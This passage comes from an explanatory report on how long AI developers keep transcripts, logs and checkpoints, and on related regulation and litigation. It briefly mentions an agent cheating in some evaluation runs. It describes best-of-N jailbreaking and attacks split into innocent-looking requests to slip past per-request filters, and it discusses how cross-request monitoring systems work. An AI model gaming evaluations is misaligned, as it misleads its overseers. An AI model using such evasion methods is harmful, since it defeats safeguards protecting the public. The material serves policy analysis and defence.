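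Storage cost is a poor reason not to set a retention period for transcripts. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged 100,000 tokens, they would take up about 192 terabytes. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical list price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost about $53,000 a year. Keeping every checkpoint is harder to justify, because a training run can produce thousands of them and each is a complete copy of a valuable secret. A developer could reasonably keep every evaluation transcript for several years but only a few checkpoints per run.

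### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many business customers had negotiated zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this term for its strongest models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds. The change did not affect consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

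The company's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). A filter that checks one request at a time cannot connect these attempts.

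A counter of blocked requests per account would expose a crude version of the attack without holding any customer content, so this example does not quite prove that Anthropic needs the text. The case for keeping the text is stronger when every step looks innocent. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which accepts the same diagnosis, described requests that each resemble ordinary research but together amount to an attempted cyberattack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Similarly, a thief who uses a bank's stolen credentials sends requests that look like the bank's own. A counter is not enough in these cases, because detecting the attack requires comparing the contents of requests.

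Anthropic argues that it must store data "for a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company has not argued that the threat requires 30 days in particular. If an attacker waited 31 days between steps, the archive would never contain two of the steps at once.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Each access is logged, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. After 30 days, the system deletes everything except flagged content and whatever the law requires Anthropic to keep.

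Customers objected anyway, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their complaints. When a firm lets another company hold its data, it has to tell its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many firms are also bound by laws on who may see privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information. These firms accepted that a person should look at a suspicious transcript, but wanted that person to be one of their own cleared employees.

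Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the comparison of the two companies' policies. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to run its verified tests on the model because its private questions would have stayed on Anthropic's servers for a month. A rule meant to make models safer thus hindered an outside evaluation. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it too.

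### Scanning records the provider does not hold

On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention to eligible API customers, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's rule, a comparison OpenAI presumably intended. On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers.

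In both designs, the customer controls the storage that holds its prompts and replies, software searches them together for patterns, and the provider's staff never see the text.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's own storage, with a planned option of OpenAI's servers under the customer's keys |
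| What the provider learns | That an alert has occurred, without access to the related data | The category and severity of the alert |
| What the customer gets | An alert that points to the related transcripts | The full alert |
| Who investigates | The customer's security team | The customer, who may choose to share material with OpenAI |
| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta | Available to a small group of companies |

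Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* gives the most specific account of Anthropic's scanning. Customers still have to keep prompts and replies for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers have to pay their cloud provider for the storage and staff the alert queue.

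Calling the result zero retention is therefore slightly misleading, because the records exist for 30 days under either version of Anthropic's rule, and the versions differ in who holds them. That difference matters a lot to a bank's lawyers. When the customer holds the records, someone investigating an attack has to ask the customer for the evidence, and an alert that contains no prompts or replies is of little use once the customer has deleted the transcript behind it.

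If the customer is also the attacker, the detailed alert would go to the organisation that caused it. OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to cut the customer off, and Anthropic would at least know that something had happened. Neither company could read the conversation to check, so each would have to decide from a label alone and could punish an innocent customer or tolerate a guilty one. Screening customers before they get these terms helps, but it doesn't stop an employee who turns malicious later.

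Privacy is also incomplete because software written by the provider must still decrypt and read every conversation, even if staff can't see it, according to the comparison article. According to the same article, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the exact criteria for an alert. OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper. It is also testing another product, Private Inference, which uses secure hardware, like the enclaves in the trials with evaluators, to hide prompts and replies from OpenAI even during processing.

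OpenAI's terms let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models if it warns them in writing. Under one replacement arrangement, it stores their content in encrypted logs that no person may read unless the law requires it. Under another, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, regardless of the contract, because US law requires it to report them.

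Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September, and Private Inference was in a closed alpha test by 25 November, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. Anthropic opened the beta of its system on 23 November. The system works on Anthropic's own platform and on the Amazon and Google clouds, with support for Microsoft's still to come, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

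In the meantime, some customers have been able to use the strongest models without retention or scanning across requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible organisations use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 under ordinary zero retention for a limited time, for their own internal applications. In June, Anthropic had called the records necessary, so this was a considerable concession. Filters on individual requests still apply, and no public evidence shows whether the lack of retention and cross-request scanning let any attack through.

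### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT. The duty to keep logs is in the rules for high-risk systems.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These include events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its sale and checking how it is operating. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. The provider and the user must each keep only the logs under their own control.

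Except for some biometric systems, the Act does not specify what the record of an event must contain. A log for the hiring software could record that applicant 412 ranked 37th at 14:02, under version 3.1 of the model, and omit the prompt, the reply and any chain of thought. Such a log might well comply with the Act but give an investigator very little to work with. Six months is also short, since the January transcript from Opus 4.6 was at least about that old when Anthropic found it.

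The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moves this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026. Under those dates, the six-month minimum does not yet apply to anyone.

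Under Article 18, providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Annex IV requires this documentation to include "test logs" and signed and dated test reports. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring raw test records, but it doesn't define a test log, so a provider might argue that a spreadsheet of scores is enough.

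The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply. They must keep their documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. For the most capable models, the documentation must include a detailed description of how the developer evaluated the model and what it found. A developer can meet that duty with a summary, and the Act sets no minimum retention period for the underlying transcripts.

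### Records under the EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary Code agree to keep descriptions of their model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They also agree to keep records of what they learn about a serious incident for at least five years from the incident or the date of the record, whichever is later.

Under the Code, the report that a developer sends to the AI Office must also include some raw records: at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs (which may be full agent transcripts) from each relevant evaluation, and any particular transcripts that materially affected the developer's view of a risk. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, five random transcripts have only about a 5% chance of including a run with cheating (1 − 0.99⁵).

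The next provision, which lets the AI Office ask later for a sufficiently large random sample of transcripts, may be more useful. A developer can't draw that sample from transcripts it has deleted, so a careful signatory has to keep the full set for some time, though the Code doesn't say how long. Adding a specific retention period would be a small change that greatly affects what regulators could re-analyse. It still wouldn't cover Meta, which declined to sign the Code.

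### California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

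SB 53's one clear retention rule applies when a developer redacts a published document, for example to protect a trade secret or public safety. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, and must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can.

If a developer redacted a figure, such as the 41 missed attacks in the earlier example, it would have to keep that figure for five years. It would not have to keep the transcripts of the 50 attacks, because they were never in the document. A later investigator could see the redacted figure but could not check whether it was correct.

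New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to keep information about specific tests and their results for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure. This was probably the most useful retention clause in any of these laws, because a pass rate alone isn't enough to replicate a test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the 2026 amendments replaced most of the text with language close to California's. They appear to have removed the clause on replicable tests. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

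### What data protection law allows

The laws above set minimum periods, while Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long personal data may be kept. Under Article 5, organisations may keep it in identifiable form for no longer than their purposes require. The article doesn't specify a number of days, so the organisation has to state a purpose and justify the period.

The same article requires purposes to be specific, so "somebody may want to look at this again" is a weak purpose. This is an obstacle to re-analysis, which is most valuable when the question is new. A developer would do better to define a purpose such as investigating security incidents, set a period based on how long incidents take to discover, and separate users' names from the text. Evidence such as the gap of at least 182 days in the Opus 4.6 case could support a period longer than 30 days.

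Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, and organisations normally have a month to respond. An organisation may refuse if a law obliges it to keep the data, if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if erasure would seriously impair scientific research that has proper safeguards. A developer could perhaps use the research exception for a carefully run safety archive, but relying on it for every chat would be risky.

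The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so it does not limit how long a developer can keep it. But the experiments in which agents identified people from redacted interviews suggest that removing names from chats often does not make them anonymous. Checkpoints are not automatically exempt either. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, since someone may be able to extract the data from it.

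This conflict is much smaller for evaluation runs, since most contain so little personal data that the GDPR is no reason to delete them after 30 days. Developers that cite privacy when they discard these runs are applying a rule for customers' chats to records that mostly don't need it.

### The New York Times orders

A court can override a company's deletion schedule, as one did with OpenAI's in 2025. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT could reproduce those articles. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and the court in New York handled them together.

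The publishers wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT gave their articles to users. They complained that OpenAI was destroying evidence every day by deleting chats, and argued that people who use a chatbot to get around a paywall are especially likely to delete the conversation. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, until further notice.

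The order covered chats that users had deleted, as well as API traffic that would have expired after 30 days. It included ChatGPT Team, the plan for smaller businesses, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the university version. It did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. OpenAI told users that the order did not change its rules on training.

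OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad, forced it to break its promises to users, conflicted with privacy law and rested on speculation about who deletes what. One ChatGPT user tried to join the case and called the order mass surveillance. Wang rejected that description, saying the order only made a private company keep data for a lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

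The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. For everyone else, it returned to deleting within 30 days.

The second dispute concerned chats that users had never deleted. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that matched the publishers' works. The publishers insisted on the whole sample, and on 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it after removing identifying details.

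OpenAI argued that all but about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations (99.99%) had nothing to do with the claims, and that each log contains a person's entire conversation, often on private matters. The publishers replied that they could not trust searches designed by their opponent. They said they also needed the other conversations to test OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT, and its suggestion that the *Times* had manipulated the chatbot to get copies of articles.

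The publishers had a good point about the statistics. A rate depends on the total as well as the number of matches, and someone who receives only the matches can't check how many the search missed. Evaluators need conversations that a monitor did not flag for the same reason. That doesn't mean lawyers had to receive copies of everything. The court could have considered letting the publishers' experts run their own code on the full sample inside OpenAI's systems, much as outside researchers did at Dailymotion.

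Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had weighed users' privacy properly, given the small share of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs involved, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting who may see the material. He also reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people who are secretly wiretapped, and held that no rule obliged the court to choose the least intrusive option.

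Stein's decision left the production order in force, but the general order to preserve deleted chats has ended. Neither ruling decided whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

OpenAI had not kept those 20 million conversations for publishers to read, but a court could still order it to hand them over. A safety archive could face the same kind of order. Keeping user chats longer increases that risk, while keeping test runs mostly exposes the developer. Storing the records on customers' servers may not avoid the problem. According to the comparison article, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court in a case against the AI company could order the disclosure of logs held there.

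### The periods side by side

| Record | Period | Source of the rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted ChatGPT and Claude chats | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Company terms | Carrying out the user's deletion |
| Claude chats that users allow for training | Up to 5 years | Anthropic's terms, October 2025 copy | Improving models |
| Flagged Claude chats | Up to 2 years, and 7 years for safety scores | Anthropic's terms, 2024 version | Enforcing usage rules |
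| Ordinary API traffic | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms | Detecting abuse |
| Business traffic to Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days, held by Anthropic or the customer, apart from temporary exemptions | Anthropic's terms | Detecting misuse across requests |
| Cached key and value tensors | Up to 24 hours | OpenAI's terms | Saving computation |
| Weights of released Claude models | The company's lifetime | Anthropic's 2025 promise | Later study and possible reuse |
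| Developers' evaluation transcripts, training attempts and intermediate checkpoints | No public commitment known | None | None stated |
| Operating logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months, once the duty applies | EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Tracing risks and monitoring use |
| Technical documentation of high-risk systems, including test logs | 10 years after the system goes on the market, once the duty applies | EU AI Act, Article 18 and Annex IV | Inspection by regulators |
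| Descriptions and results of evaluations of the most capable models | At least 10 years after release | EU Code of Practice | Inspection by the AI Office |
| Serious incident records | At least 5 years | EU Code of Practice | Investigation and reporting |
| Information removed from published safety documents | 5 years | California's SB 53 | Later checks on redactions |
| Chats that OpenAI set aside under the 2025 order | Until the court or the parties release them | Court order in the *New York Times* case | Evidence |
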